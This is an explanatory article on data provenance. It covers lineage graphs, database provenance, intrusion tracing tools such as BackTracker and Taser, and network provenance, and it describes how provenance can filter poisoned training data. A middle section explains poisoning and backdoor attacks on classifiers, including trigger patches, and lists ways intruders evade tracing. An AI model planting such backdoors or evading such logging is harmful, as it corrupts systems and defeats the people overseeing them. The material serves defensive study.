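# Data provenance as lineage metadata: from tracing computer intrusions to filtering poisoned training data

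## What a provenance record says about a data point

Data provenance, also called lineage, is the recorded history of a piece of data: which device or account produced it, what operations changed it, and what other data it came from. From the early 2000s, security researchers built such records to reconstruct break-ins on computers and networks, working back from a damaged file to the intruder's way in. In 2017, a team at IBM Research used provenance to protect machine-learning systems, which learn from examples that may come from people who want the system to fail. The team used the examples' history to decide which ones to remove before training.

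*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) defines provenance data as the metadata attached to a data point that shows which operations led to its creation, origin and manipulation. A data point is one example in a collection, such as an image, a tweet or a card payment. According to the paper, this metadata typically includes the device that gathered the data, the version of its firmware (the software built into the device), a user id and a timestamp.

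### One image and its record

Take an invented case. A company trains a program to tell from security-camera pictures whether a person is in view. One of its training examples is a small picture with the label "person", and the record attached to it might look like this:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Device | camera 7 |
| Firmware version | 2.1 |
| Time of recording | 4 March 2026, 14:07:31 |
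| Parent file | frame 0981, the full picture |
| Processing step | crop to 224 by 224 pixels |
| Account that ran the crop | store-ops |
| Labeller | annotator 12 |

Nothing in the table describes the picture itself. Someone who had only the record could not tell whether the label is right.

Baracaldo and colleagues call a field, such as the device, a provenance feature. They call one value of that field, such as camera 7, a provenance signature (unrelated to cryptographic signatures). All the data points that share a signature form a segment. The picture above belongs to several segments, including everything from camera 7, everything recorded under firmware 2.1 and everything labelled by annotator 12. The choice of feature matters because hijacking camera 7 would corrupt the first of these segments, while bribing annotator 12 would corrupt the last and leave most of camera 7's pictures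 intact.

Provenance can be recorded without special software. If the training data are tweets, the account that posted each tweet is a provenance feature. Even if someone hacked the account, the tweet still came from it. In the paper's other example, a credit card fraudster can misreport a transaction to the card company but cannot change which account it posts to. In both cases the origin is accurate even though the content is false. The origin remains useful because an attacker probably controls only a few accounts, so the bad data are concentrated in them. This assumes that nobody has forged the record, and preventing forgery requires separate protection.

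### The same record as a graph

A table loses the order of events, so researchers draw a provenance graph, in which the nodes are data, processes or people and the edges show what depended on what. *The Open Provenance Model Core Specification (v1.1)* (Moreau, Clifford and colleagues, 2010) defines a widely used version with three kinds of node. An artifact is a piece of state that does not change, a process is an action that results in new artifacts, and an agent is a person or thing that enables or controls a process. Because artifacts cannot change, a file before an edit and the same file after it count as two artifacts, each with its own history. Edges run from effect to cause, and the graph has no loops.

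The graph for the camera picture starts at the finished example, which is the cropped picture together with its label. The example points to the labelling step, which points to the cropped picture it used and to annotator 12, who controlled the step. The cropped picture points to the cropping step, which points to frame 0981 and to the account store-ops. Frame 0981 points to the recording step, which points to camera 7 and to firmware 2.1.

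Backward tracing means starting from an effect and following these edges to its possible causes. Suppose a supervisor finds a picture of an empty corridor labelled "person". She traces back through the labelling step to annotator 12, who may have clicked the wrong button. She then traces back through the cropping step to frame 0981, where she can check whether the crop cut out a person who was in the full picture. Finally, she traces back through the recording step to the camera.

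Forward tracing goes against the edges, from a cause to everything it may have affected. If the manufacturer announces that firmware 2.1 stamped the wrong time on its recordings, the company can start at the firmware node and collect every recording that used it, then the frames, the crops, the labelled examples, and any model whose training set included them. (Some security tools draw their arrows from cause to effect, in which case a backward trace runs against the arrows. The result is the same.)

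The words "possible" and "may have" are needed because a process can use something that has no effect on what it produces. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint, but few people would say that the painting derives from it. Similarly, if annotator 12 had a reference photograph open while labelling, the graph has a "used" edge to that photograph whether or not she looked at it. Derivation requires a chain of use and production between two things, but the chain alone does not prove it. Somebody has to assert the derivation separately, and *PROV-DM* does not specify how they should establish it.

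Moreau and colleagues deliberately chose this weak notion of dependency for the Open Provenance Model. They expected that most systems would log what their components did without knowing how each component used its inputs internally, and a stricter standard would have excluded those systems. With the weaker one, a trace tends to return too much.

### Databases and scientific workflows

The idea comes from database research as well as security. By 2001, database researchers had a version that is more exact than the security version, because a database query is a formula and one can calculate which rows its answer depends on. In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguished two kinds of provenance for a piece of data in a query's answer. Its "why" provenance is the source data that had some influence on its being there, and its "where" provenance is the location from which the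 query copied it. In slides for a May 2001 talk, *Data Provenance*, they observed that this information typically disappears when people copy, transcribe or transform databases, and called the loss an acute problem in some scientific databases.

*Provenance in Databases*, a survey by Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), illustrates the difference between the "why" and the "where" of an answer with a travel portal. One table lists agencies with their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour, and the answer includes HarborCruz, 831-3000. The "why" of that answer is two rows, the agency's row in the first table and the row for its boat trip to Monterey in the second. The "where" of the word "HarborCruz" is the name cell in the agency's row.

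A second agency, BayTours, sells two boat tours. A plain list of contributing rows has three entries: the agency and both tours. Cheney and colleagues point out that this list doesn't show that the agency plus either tour would have been enough, so BayTours would stay in the answer if one tour were deleted. They also warn that rewriting the query to take the name from the tours table would change the name's "where" provenance without changing the answer. The recorded origin therefore depends partly on how the query was written, even in this simple setting.

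Scientists who ran long chains of programs over their data, known as workflows, wanted provenance so that they could repeat an analysis, but their systems all recorded it differently. After a workshop in Chicago in May 2006, they set up the first Provenance Challenge, in which sixteen teams took the same brain-imaging workflow and answered the same questions about where its outputs came from. Thirteen teams then tried exchanging records. According to the Open Provenance Model project's website, the model grew out of this series, was drafted at a meeting in Salt Lake City in August 2007, and came out as version 1.00 that December.

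PROV followed in April 2013 as a recommendation of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets standards for the web. It covers much the same ground under slightly different names, and any system can translate its own records into it. The nearest equivalents are these:

| Open Provenance Model | PROV | In the camera example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| artifact | entity | frame 0981 |
| process | activity | the cropping step |
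| agent | agent | annotator 12 |
| used | used | cropping step → frame 0981 |
| was generated by | wasGeneratedBy | cropped picture → cropping step |
| was derived from | wasDerivedFrom | cropped picture → frame 0981 |
| was triggered by | wasInformedBy | cropping step → recording step |
| was controlled by | wasAssociatedWith | labelling step → annotator 12 |
| (none of the five edge types) | wasAttributedTo | frame 0981 → camera 7 |

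PROV also lets users attach provenance to a provenance record, through what Moreau and Missier call a bundle. A reader may want to know who wrote the record, as with any other data.

### Learning from examples, and spoiling them

The camera company's program is a classifier, which assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, here "person" or "empty". A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the classifier's rules by adjusting it until its answers fit a training set of labelled examples. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Because a classifier can score well on its training examples by largely memorising them, developers measure accuracy on a test set, which they keep out of training. A classifier that labels 930 of 1,000 test pictures correctly has an accuracy of 93%.

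In a poisoning attack, somebody adds or alters training data to change what the model learns. The risk is greatest for systems that keep learning from incoming data. Baracaldo and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from Twitter users. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. Its target was a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

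The crudest poisoning attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers overall accuracy until the model is useless. In an early case from 2008, researchers filled spam emails with many words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these emails learned to associate ordinary words with spam and blocked real messages. Flipping labels can also make a model useless, although NIST notes that this may require poisoning a large share of the training data. The camera company would probably notice such an attack because accuracy would visibly drop.

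In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants errors on a few chosen inputs. A burglar, for example, might want the classifier to answer "empty" for pictures of himself and behave normally for everybody else. If he controls the labels, a few pictures of himself labelled "empty" may be enough. Researchers mostly study the harder clean-label version, where the attacker supplies pictures but somebody else labels them. He then has to alter the pictures so that the model learns the error even when an honest labeller labels them correctly. NIST describes targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

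A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In BadNets, the 2017 work that NIST credits as the first backdoor poisoning attack, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a target class. The classifier learned to connect the patch with the class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. The attacker has to act twice, first on the training data and later by showing the trigger to the finished model. Testing the model in between may not reveal the backdoor, because an ordinary test set contains no triggers and accuracy on it may hardly change.

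Papers categorize these attacks slightly differently. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses the same three categories but calls the first "untargeted", while *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) counts backdoors as a form of targeted attack. More importantly for provenance, the 2017 IBM paper assumes an attacker with only the first aim, lowering overall accuracy, so it can't be assumed that its results apply to backdoors.

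A defender who judges suspect data by their effect on a model needs a trusted set, a small body of data believed clean, to measure that effect. The camera company might have two employees check 300 pictures by hand, or use only pictures from cameras inside a locked room. Baracaldo and colleagues mention both manual curation and well-controlled sources, but note that a defender may have neither, because checking labels costs money and there is no time to do so in a system that must learn in real time. The defender may also be wrong that the set is clean, and even a clean set can fail to expose a backdoor if none of its pictures contains the trigger.

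### Looking at the data, and asking the model

Provenance differs from content inspection, the more common way of cleaning a training set, which needs no record of origin. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to examine the training examples, often through a neural network's internal representations of them, and remove or repair those that look anomalous. This relies on poisoned examples being different from the rest, and NIST reports that it works better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data than when the attack is stealthy. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that samples from clean-label attacks and stealthy backdoors can look statistically ordinary and get past standard anomaly detectors.

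Two identical pictures can have entirely different provenance records, and a defender hopes to exploit this extra information. Provenance does not replace inspecting the data or testing the model, since a record naming camera 7 as the source is not evidence of anything until somebody has a reason to suspect camera 7. NIST gives provenance a smaller role in its advice on availability attacks. It recommends cleaning the data by other means first, then using provenance and integrity checks to protect the cleaned set, whereas the IBM team used provenance during the cleaning.

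The other related method is influence estimation, which starts from the trained model and estimates which examples shaped its behaviour. A provenance graph can't show this. Once the company adds its finished classifier to the graph, a backward trace from any wrong answer leads to the whole training set, without distinguishing the pictures that mattered most. Similarly, the plain list of rows for BayTours didn't show that the agency needed only one of its two tours to appear in the answer. NIST describes influence functions as a statistical method for determining which training samples most influenced a prediction, and discusses them as a tool that attackers have used to craft poisoned samples. Researchers often call influence estimation "data attribution", which can be confusing because in PROV attribution means ascribing a thing to the agent responsible for it. An influence estimate might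 identify twenty pictures behind a wrong answer, but an investigator would still need their provenance records to find out that all twenty passed through annotator 12.

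## Tracing break-ins on a single computer, from 2003

An administrator finds that somebody has replaced the login program on one of her machines. She knows there is an intruder but not how he got in, and if she only restores the program, he can come back the same way. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003; longer journal version, 2005) presented BackTracker, a tool for this problem. It starts from the suspicious thing she noticed, called the detection point, and works back through the events that could have caused it.

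Administrators already had other evidence. A web server's log might contain the request that let the intruder in, but it usually records little of what he did next. A recording of the network traffic is hard to use if he encrypted it. The disk holds the final state of the files but not the steps that led to it. These sources all mix the intruder's actions with those of legitimate users, so somebody had to reconstruct the sequence by hand.

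BackTracker logs activity in the operating system, the software that programs go through to open a file or start another program. King and Chen chose this level as a compromise. An application's log is easier to understand, but it doesn't cover programs an intruder brings in, and an intruder with administrator rights can switch it off. A log of every machine instruction would be complete, but an administrator couldn't make sense of it quickly.

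### Which events create a dependency

BackTracker tracks three kinds of object. A process is a running program, from its creation to its exit. A file consists of its contents, owner, permissions and modification time. BackTracker identifies each file by its number on the disk, so a renamed file keeps its history. A filename is the directory entry that connects a name to a file. Filenames need separate treatment because an intruder can do damage by changing names alone. For example, he can make the system accept out-of-date passwords by swapping the names of the current and backup password files, without changing the contents of either file.

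Programs request services from the operating system through system calls, some of which make one object depend on another. The main ones are below, with arrows pointing from cause to effect.

| Event | Typical system calls | Dependency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A process creates another | fork, clone | parent → child |
| A process writes a file | write, writev | process → file |
| A process reads or executes a file | read, readv, execve | file → process |
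| A process creates, renames or deletes a name | creat, rename, unlink | process → filename |
| A process uses a name | open, stat | filename → process |

Receiving data from the network counts as reading a file. The prototype only partly covered filenames, and King and Chen left events involving them out of their test results.

King and Chen also left out events that give an intruder little control. For example, a process that lists the contents of the shared folder /tmp strictly depends on every process that ever created, renamed or deleted a name there. Logging all these dependencies would add far too many connections to the graph. King and Chen argue that leaving them out makes little difference. Suppose an intruder wants a backdoor to appear whenever a certain filename turns up in /tmp. Existing programs rarely do anything that drastic in response to a new filename, so the intruder would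 have to write and run his own program, and BackTracker logs both steps.

Each dependency also has a time interval, which normally starts when the program makes the call and ends when the call returns. Time is measured by counting events. The intervals rule out some false dependencies, since a process that read a file at time 10 can't have picked up something that another process wrote there at time 12. Tracking each access to memory that two processes share is too difficult, so BackTracker treats all the accesses as one long event, lasting from the creation of the child process until one of the two exits or loads a different program.

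### Reading the log backwards

After the break-in, the administrator runs a program called GraphGen, which builds a provenance graph of everything that could have affected the detection point. King and Chen illustrate it with a log of nine events, at times 0 to 8. The detection point is file X at time 10, meaning the administrator knows X had the wrong contents by then.

GraphGen starts with a graph that contains only file X and gives X a time threshold of 10. An event is relevant to an object only if it happens before that object's threshold. GraphGen then reads the log from the last event to the first and checks whether each event affects something already in the graph.

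| Time | Event | What GraphGen does | Threshold of the new object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | affects nothing in the graph | ignores it | |
| 7 | affects nothing in the graph | ignores it | |
| 6 | process C → file X | adds process C | 6 |
| 5 | file 1 → process C | adds file 1 | 5 |
| 4 | process A → process C | adds process A | 4 |
| 3 | file 0 → process A | adds file 0 | 3 |
| 2 | affects nothing in the graph | ignores it | |
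| 1 | process B → file 1 | adds process B | 1 |
| 0 | process A → process B | adds only the edge, since A is already there | |

Process C gets a threshold of 6 because it wrote to X at time 6, and nothing that happened to C later could have changed that write. The finished graph has two routes back from X to process A. One is direct, because A created C, and the other goes through file 1, which B wrote at time 1 and C read at time 5.

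The thresholds are redundant in this example because of the reading order: GraphGen has already passed everything that happened after time 6 when it adds C to the graph. They become necessary when an event lasts for a while. Suppose process P affects object O from time x to time y, and O's threshold is t. GraphGen adds P if the event began before O's threshold (x < t). It sets P's threshold to the smaller of t and y, because nothing that happened to P after that could have affected O before t through this event.

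King and Chen illustrate this by changing one event so that process B writes to file 1 from time 1 to time 7. GraphGen sorts such events by when they end, so, working backward, it reaches this one at time 7, before file 1 is in the graph, and keeps it in memory. When file 1 enters the graph at time 5, GraphGen returns to the stored event and, because the write began before time 5, adds process B with a threshold of 5.

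### Attacks on a decoy machine

King and Chen tested BackTracker on a honeypot, a machine set up for intruders to attack. The honeypot ran a default installation of Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had known security holes. They put the whole system inside a virtual machine and ran the logger outside it, where an intruder inside could not reach the log.

On 12 March 2003, King and Chen noticed a modified copy of the login program. The log for that day had about 1.2 million events. GraphGen reduced these to 9,825 events connecting 5,281 objects, still too many for a person to go through. Many of the irrelevant events came from files that link unrelated sessions. For example, each new command shell reads a history file that earlier shells have written, so every shell appears to depend on all the shells before it. King and Chen filtered out four such files, along with all files that nobody had written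 to during the period and small helper processes that only return a result to their parent. This left 24 objects and 28 events.

The remaining graph was fairly easy to follow. The attacker had come in through the Apache web server, downloaded a rootkit (a package of tools for keeping control of a machine) and saved it under /tmp. Later, one of the paper's two authors logged in, noticed the strange file and ran it out of curiosity, which installed the modified login program. The trace led back to the web server even though the attacker hadn't run the rootkit himself.

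The other tests gave graphs of similar size. The bind and ptrace attacks happened on the same day and share a log, but starting from a different detection point for each was enough to separate them. King and Chen carried out the last attack themselves while the machine was busy.

| Attack | Events in the log | Objects in the graph before filtering | After filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bind | 1,204,166 | 5,281 | 24 |
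| ptrace | 1,204,166 | 552 | 20 |
| openssl-too | 382,955 | 495 | 28 |
| self (simulated) | 55,894,869 | 717 | 56 |

There are only four cases, and in all of them the attacker entered through the web server. King and Chen also developed the filtering rules using the bind attack, so its reduction to 24 objects slightly overstates how well the rules work. Hiding files that nobody wrote to can't break a chain of events within the log, but ignoring the shell history or another shared file could remove a link needed to trace the break-in.

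The paper's most prominent overhead figures, 9% more running time and 1.2 GB of log data a day, come from the simulated attack, during which the machine served web pages for a benchmark and repeatedly compiled the Linux kernel. In the real attacks, the honeypot was idle most of the time, the measured slowdown was 0%, and the log grew by at most 0.017 GB a day. GraphGen initially took three hours to process the simulated attack's log. After King and Chen moved the events into a database, it took 26 seconds.

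King and Chen list several ways to defeat BackTracker. An intruder who takes over the kernel, the core of the operating system, can act untracked, and the virtual machine doesn't prevent this. He can also steal a password, send it to himself and log in with it a week later. A trace from the second visit stops at the login, because only the intruder's memory links the two visits, but the administrator at least learns that somebody has stolen a password. The intruder can also read every recently written file before doing his damage, which implicates all the processes that wrote them.

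### Undoing the damage

Once the administrator knows how the intruder got in, she still has to trace forward from the break-in to repair the files. King and Chen expected forward tracing to be much harder. If an intruder changes the password file, everyone who logs in afterwards reads it, and every file they then modify looks contaminated.

Goel, Po and colleagues addressed this problem in *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (2005). The usual remedy was to restore a disk snapshot from before the attack, which also discards everything legitimate users have done since. Taser is designed to keep their work. It logs system calls to a separate machine, and when somebody discovers an attack, it traces back from the detection point, as BackTracker does. The administrator identifies the source, such as a particular remote connection. Taser then reads the log forwards and marks as tainted every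 process, file and socket (a network connection) that the source may have affected.

Taser leaves untainted files as they are. To repair the contents of a tainted file, it starts from the snapshot version and replays the logged legitimate writes that came before the first tainted one. Names and permissions are simpler to repair because the log records their full state after every change, so Taser only needs to reapply the last legitimate state. Removing bad examples from a training set and retraining is similar, but retraining recomputes the model from the remaining data, while Taser can only repeat operations it has logged.

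The hard part is deciding how far the taint should spread. If it spreads too far, users lose their work, and if it stops too early, some of the intruder's changes survive. Goel and colleagues tested three settings. The strict one ignores only signals and messages between processes. The middle one also ignores reads of file names and attributes, and the loose one ignores reads of file contents as well. They staged four attacks and two administrative mistakes on a machine that ran a web photo album, then tested recovery after a day and after a week. The table gives the results after a week. The first number in each pair is how many legitimate operations Taser wrongly reversed, and the second is how many harmful ones it missed.

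| Scenario | Correct repairs | Snapshot | Strict | Middle | Loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal pictures hidden in a user's folder | 507 | 4,154 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Source code deleted | 739 | 5,338 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Grades file altered and copied | 167 | 4,617 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Database records deleted | 3 | 2,557 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
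| Software installed in the wrong place | 350 | 5,006 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Guest account with a weak password | 39 | 4,982 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

All three settings did far better than the snapshot, but the strict and middle settings needed hand tuning. In the first scenario, the attacker edited the password files to create an account for himself. Every later login read those files and became tainted, as King and Chen had feared. Goel and colleagues therefore added the password files to a white list of files that do not pass on taint. When they reran the test, the middle setting missed two pictures that the attacker had uploaded two days later through his new account. The strict setting caught them because the upload session had touched the account's tainted home directory.

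No setting was best in every case. Goel and colleagues suggest running all of them and checking by hand only the repairs that differ between settings, which were few in these tests.

In the database scenario, Taser could not recover updates that other clients made after the attacker had deleted some records, because those updates changed a file that was already tainted. Recovery was also slow if the attack had gone unnoticed for long. One day after the attack, identifying the tainted objects took about four minutes, but after a week it took about an hour. Logging reduced the throughput of a heavily loaded web server by 7.4%.

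### Recording the whole system

BackTracker and Taser could trace only what their loggers had captured, and several later systems focused on capturing more. Inam, Chen and colleagues survey this work in *SoK* (2023), a title shared by many computer security surveys and short for "systematization of knowledge". One influential system, PASS, collects provenance in the part of the kernel that handles file operations. Because Unix-like systems base nearly all kernel services on files, this captures much the same activity as logging system calls.

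Hi-Fi (2012), Linux Provenance Modules (2015) and CamFlow (2017) instead use the Linux security hooks, points in the kernel where security software can check an operation before allowing it. Other researchers had already examined whether the hooks cover every security-sensitive operation, so a recorder that uses them benefits from that work. It also starts early enough in the boot process that an investigator can trace all activity back to the first process. Han, Pasquier and Seltzer, who had all worked on CamFlow, make a similar case for the hooks in *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018). They note that it is harder to ensure a graph is complete when it is rebuilt from an ordinary audit log.

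Linux makes some of its checks before it reaches the hooks, so a recorder can miss an attempt to open a forbidden file if an earlier check refuses it. Hi-Fi was an early trial of the approach. Linux Provenance Modules generalised it and added protections for the recorder itself, and CamFlow made it faster and easier to maintain.

### Dependency explosion

Even a complete log does not show how a process used its inputs, so the Open Provenance Model uses a weak notion of dependency. To be safe, a tracer has to treat every output as dependent on all the inputs before it. If a web browser runs for a week, loads a thousand pages and then saves one file, the graph connects that file to all thousand pages. Security researchers call this problem dependency explosion.

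Taser's photo album had the same problem. It ran on a web server whose processes each handled many visitors in turn, so one malicious connection could taint everything the process did later. Goel and colleagues addressed this by starting a new interval whenever a server process read from a different connection. In the guest-account scenario, recovery a day after the attack reversed 415 legitimate operations without these intervals and 11 with them, under both the strict and middle settings.

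BEEP, which Lee and colleagues presented in 2013, applies splitting to a wider range of programs. Many long-running programs consist of a loop that waits for a request and then handles it. BEEP finds this loop by observing the program during training runs, then modifies the program to write a marker in the log each time it begins another round. Each round is a unit of work that an investigator can treat almost as a separate process. In the browser example, the saved file would then depend mainly on the page it came from.

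Somebody has to modify each program for this to work, and BEEP also needs the program to have a suitable loop. A later method called MPI can divide a program's work by larger structures, such as browser tabs, but the user must first mark those structures in the source code. OmegaLog works out the units from log messages the program already produces, so the program doesn't have to be changed. Inam and colleagues point out that when a method relies on a program to mark its own units, an intruder who has taken over the program can make it report false boundaries.

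### Shrinking the logs

The amount of data is another obstacle. Inam and colleagues cite rates of 1 to 33 GB per machine per day. Some companies delete their logs after a few days, but intruders can go unnoticed in a network for weeks or months. Researchers have therefore proposed many ways to discard records that an investigator is unlikely to need.

Inam and colleagues wrote their own versions of eight of these methods and ran them on the same data, because the published figures mostly came from each inventor's own tests. The four datasets, ranging from 6.9 to 252 GB, came from exercises that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran in 2018 and 2019. In these exercises, attackers broke into monitored machines and organisers documented the attackers' actions.

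The methods differ in what they discard. LogGC drops records of temporary files and other activity that no longer affects the system's state. NodeMerge combines the read-only files that a program loads whenever it starts. CPR removes repeated events between the same two objects unless the source has received new input in between. S-DPR goes further and keeps only the edges that a backward trace needs to reach the same objects. An investigator can still find everything that led to a damaged file, but the direct link between two of those objects may be missing.

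S-DPR alone reduced the logs by 87.3%. All eight methods together reduced them by 90.7%, so the other seven added only 3.4 percentage points. Results also depended heavily on the machine. S-DPR removed over 90% of one dataset but under 60% of another, where a larger share of events involved processes rather than file reads and writes.

Combining the eight methods with ordinary file compression worked much better. The eight methods alone made the logs 10.8 times smaller, and the common compression program gzip alone made them 22.8 times smaller. Applying gzip after the eight methods made them 185.4 times smaller. Inam and colleagues calculated that a company with room for three days of raw logs could keep 32 days with the eight methods, 68 days with gzip, or a year and a half with both. The main disadvantage of gzip is having to unpack the whole log before searching it. In a test on a small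 part of one dataset, a backward trace took 0.58 seconds on average instead of 0.0004.

### Detecting intrusions from the graph

BackTracker can be used only after somebody notices a problem, but later researchers have tried to detect problems from the same records. Han and colleagues describe the approach as learning what a system's provenance graph normally looks like and then searching for parts that differ. They give the example of an insider who runs a script to collect documents from a server. Collecting the documents and sending a file to another computer may each be permissible, but the graph connects the two actions in a chain that may be unusual even though each step is ordinary.

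Shrinking the logs can damage this kind of detection. Inam and colleagues applied each of the eight methods to one of the DARPA datasets, then trained three detectors on each result. One detector, DeepLog, examines the log in one-second stretches.

| Log used | Reduction | Stretches with an attack that DeepLog caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full log | 0% | 27 of 31 | 24 |
| NodeMerge | 10.4% | 27 of 31 | 24 |
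| PCAR | 37.1% | 25 of 31 | 29 |
| LogApprox | 60.8% | 23 of 30 | 47 |
| S-DPR | 92.5% | 4 of 28 | 78 |

Inam and colleagues thought PCAR, which merges events from unusually busy processes, offered one of the better compromises. The other two detectors were affected less. On the S-DPR log, StreamSpot still gave an attack a higher anomaly score than normal activity, but the gap had narrowed from 0.44 to 0.19. ProvDetector, which looks for the 20 most suspicious paths in the graph, found only 55% of the paths it had originally picked out.

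The test used a single dataset with few attacks, and for StreamSpot and ProvDetector the researchers had to construct one purely malicious graph and one purely harmless one. But the drop for DeepLog is large, and it makes the 185-fold reduction less attractive because that figure includes S-DPR. Gzip alone loses no information, so a company that wants to run a detector over old logs could accept the 22.8-fold reduction and decompress the logs first.

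Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, find that existing provenance-based detection systems still need significant manual intervention in practice, partly because attack techniques, legitimate programs and detection rules keep changing. Their system, OmniSec, uses a large language model to combine knowledge of how attacks look, intelligence about particular attackers and records of an organisation's normal behaviour. They report that it outperforms earlier systems on public benchmarks. Such benchmarks are hard to build. Han and colleagues noted in 2018 that a whole graph shouldn't be labelled as an intrusion, since most of it may be harmless and a detector could get credit for flagging the wrong part.

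## Tracing across networks and protecting the record from forgery, 2005 to 2017

A trace on a single computer ends when it reaches a network connection. If the intruder came from another machine in the same organisation, the administrator has to start a new trace there. In 2005, King, Mao and colleagues extended BackTracker to continue a trace from machine to machine (*Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*).

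Their tool, BDB, also logs the network messages that each process sends and receives. It joins the logs of two machines by matching each message's source address, destination address and sequence number. If process 1 on machine A sent a message and process 2 on machine B received it, the graph gets an edge from process 1 to process 2. BDB traces forward as well as backward, so an administrator can find where the attack entered and then look for other machines it reached.

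Following every message would make the graph far too large. Suppose an intruder on machine A breaks into file server B, looks at the department's web site from there, and then launches a worm. A backward trace from the worm reaches the message from A, but also the web server and possibly other people who visited the site. A simple rule is to find the earliest process in the backward graph that received anything from the network and follow the last message it received. This works for a worm that breaks into a network service and immediately starts a command shell, because the last message before the shell is probably the attack.

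King and colleagues tested the rule by releasing a modified copy of the Slapper worm on four web servers, only one of which was open to the internet. After an alarm on one of the internal servers, BDB traced the worm back to the public server and then forward to the other two. The final graphs contained 251 of the roughly 1.6 million events in the logs.

An attacker who knows the rule can defeat it by waiting for someone else's request to arrive before taking the next step. In a second test, on 12 machines, King and colleagues carried out an attack by hand and used Snort, a program that flags suspicious network traffic, to choose which messages to follow. BDB found all five compromised machines and narrowed 814,262 objects to 420.

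They also used the graph to sort through Snort's many false alarms. Over two days on two exposed machines, Snort raised 39 alerts. The graph connected only one to a process with administrator rights, and that alert came from a real break-in. A manual check found a second break-in, which the graph had not singled out because the attacker never gained those rights.

BDB needs a modified kernel on every machine. A trace stops at any machine without one, so an intruder can break the chain by passing through it. BDB also assumes that the logs have not been falsified. This is a stronger assumption across a network, because an attacker may already control several of the machines that supply them.

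### Why a router holds an entry

A router forwards traffic using a table of routes, many of them learned from its neighbours, so an operator who finds a strange route may have to look at other routers to explain it. Network provenance is the record of how an entry in the table came about. In 2010, *Efficient Querying and Maintenance of Network Provenance at Internet-Scale*, by Zhou, Sherr and colleagues, adapted database provenance to this purpose. Their system, ExSPAN, treats a routing table entry like a row in a query's answer, derived by rules from other entries.

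Take three routers, a, b and c. The link from a to b costs 3, the link from b to c costs 2, and the direct link from a to c costs 5. The routers apply three rules:

1. A direct link gives a path with the same cost as the link.
2. If a neighbour has a best path to the destination, the router can use it by adding the cost of reaching that neighbour.
3. The best path is the cheapest one the router knows.

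Router a finds that its best path to c costs 5, and there are two derivations of that entry. One uses the direct link. The other uses the link between a and b together with the link between b and c. If α, β and γ stand for these three links in that order, ExSPAN can write the provenance as

α + β · γ

The plus sign means "or" and the dot means "and", so α alone would be enough.

ExSPAN can also record only which routers took part, in this case as a + a · b. This reduces to a because an operator who trusts router a can accept the entry whether or not she trusts b. A third option is to group routers into trust domains, such as all the routers of one company.

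A network may have thousands of routers, and sending each entry with its full history would use a lot of bandwidth. ExSPAN instead sends a pointer with each entry and leaves the history on the routers that produced it. This keeps ordinary messages small, but an operator who wants an explanation has to wait while the system follows the pointers from router to router, and has to trust what each router returns.

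### Machines that give false answers

Zhou, Fei and colleagues (2011), in *Secure Network Provenance*, dropped that last assumption. They assume that an attacker controls some of the machines and can change their software and forge or destroy anything stored on them, including the provenance. The operator, whom they call Alice, doesn't know which machines are compromised and trusts only her own computer. When she asks why a route changed, a compromised router might return a plausible but false explanation, or one that blames an honest router.

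An existing system called PeerReview could already detect machines that departed from the software they were supposed to run, but Zhou and colleagues explain why running ExSPAN on top of PeerReview isn't enough. PeerReview takes time to report a fault, and in the meantime the attacker can corrupt the provenance graph, including parts stored on other machines. PeerReview would expose this first attack but not repair the graph, so the attacker could then use the damaged graph to carry out a second attack that leaves no visible trace.

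Secure network provenance (SNP) therefore assigns every step in the graph to one machine. Suppose router b reports to router a that a can reach c through b. The graph has separate nodes for b deriving the path, b sending the message, a receiving it, and a treating the path as real. If b made up the path, b's sending step is the faulty one. Router a acted correctly on what it received, so Alice has no reason to blame it.

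The graph also keeps entries that no longer exist. Otherwise an attacker could stop an investigation by deleting whatever incriminated him.

### How SNooPy commits and checks the logs

SNooPy, the system that implements SNP, uses two standard cryptographic tools. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same value. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

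Each machine keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives and of its local inputs, such as the costs of its own links. Every entry has a hash that also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ time ‖ type ‖ content)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the pieces together. When router b sends a message to router a, the following happens:

1. Router b adds the message to its log and computes the new hash.
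2. It sends a the message together with the previous hash, the time, and its signature on the time and the new hash.
3. Router a recomputes the new hash from these pieces. If the signature is wrong or the time is too far from its own clock, it discards the message.
4. Otherwise, a stores the signed hash, adds the message to its own log and returns an acknowledgement that contains a signed hash of its own.
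5. Router b checks the acknowledgement and stores it. If none arrives in time, b notifies the person who maintains the system.

The signed hash commits b to its whole log up to that point, since each hash depends on all the earlier ones. If b later alters an old entry, the hashes no longer match the ones it signed for its neighbours.

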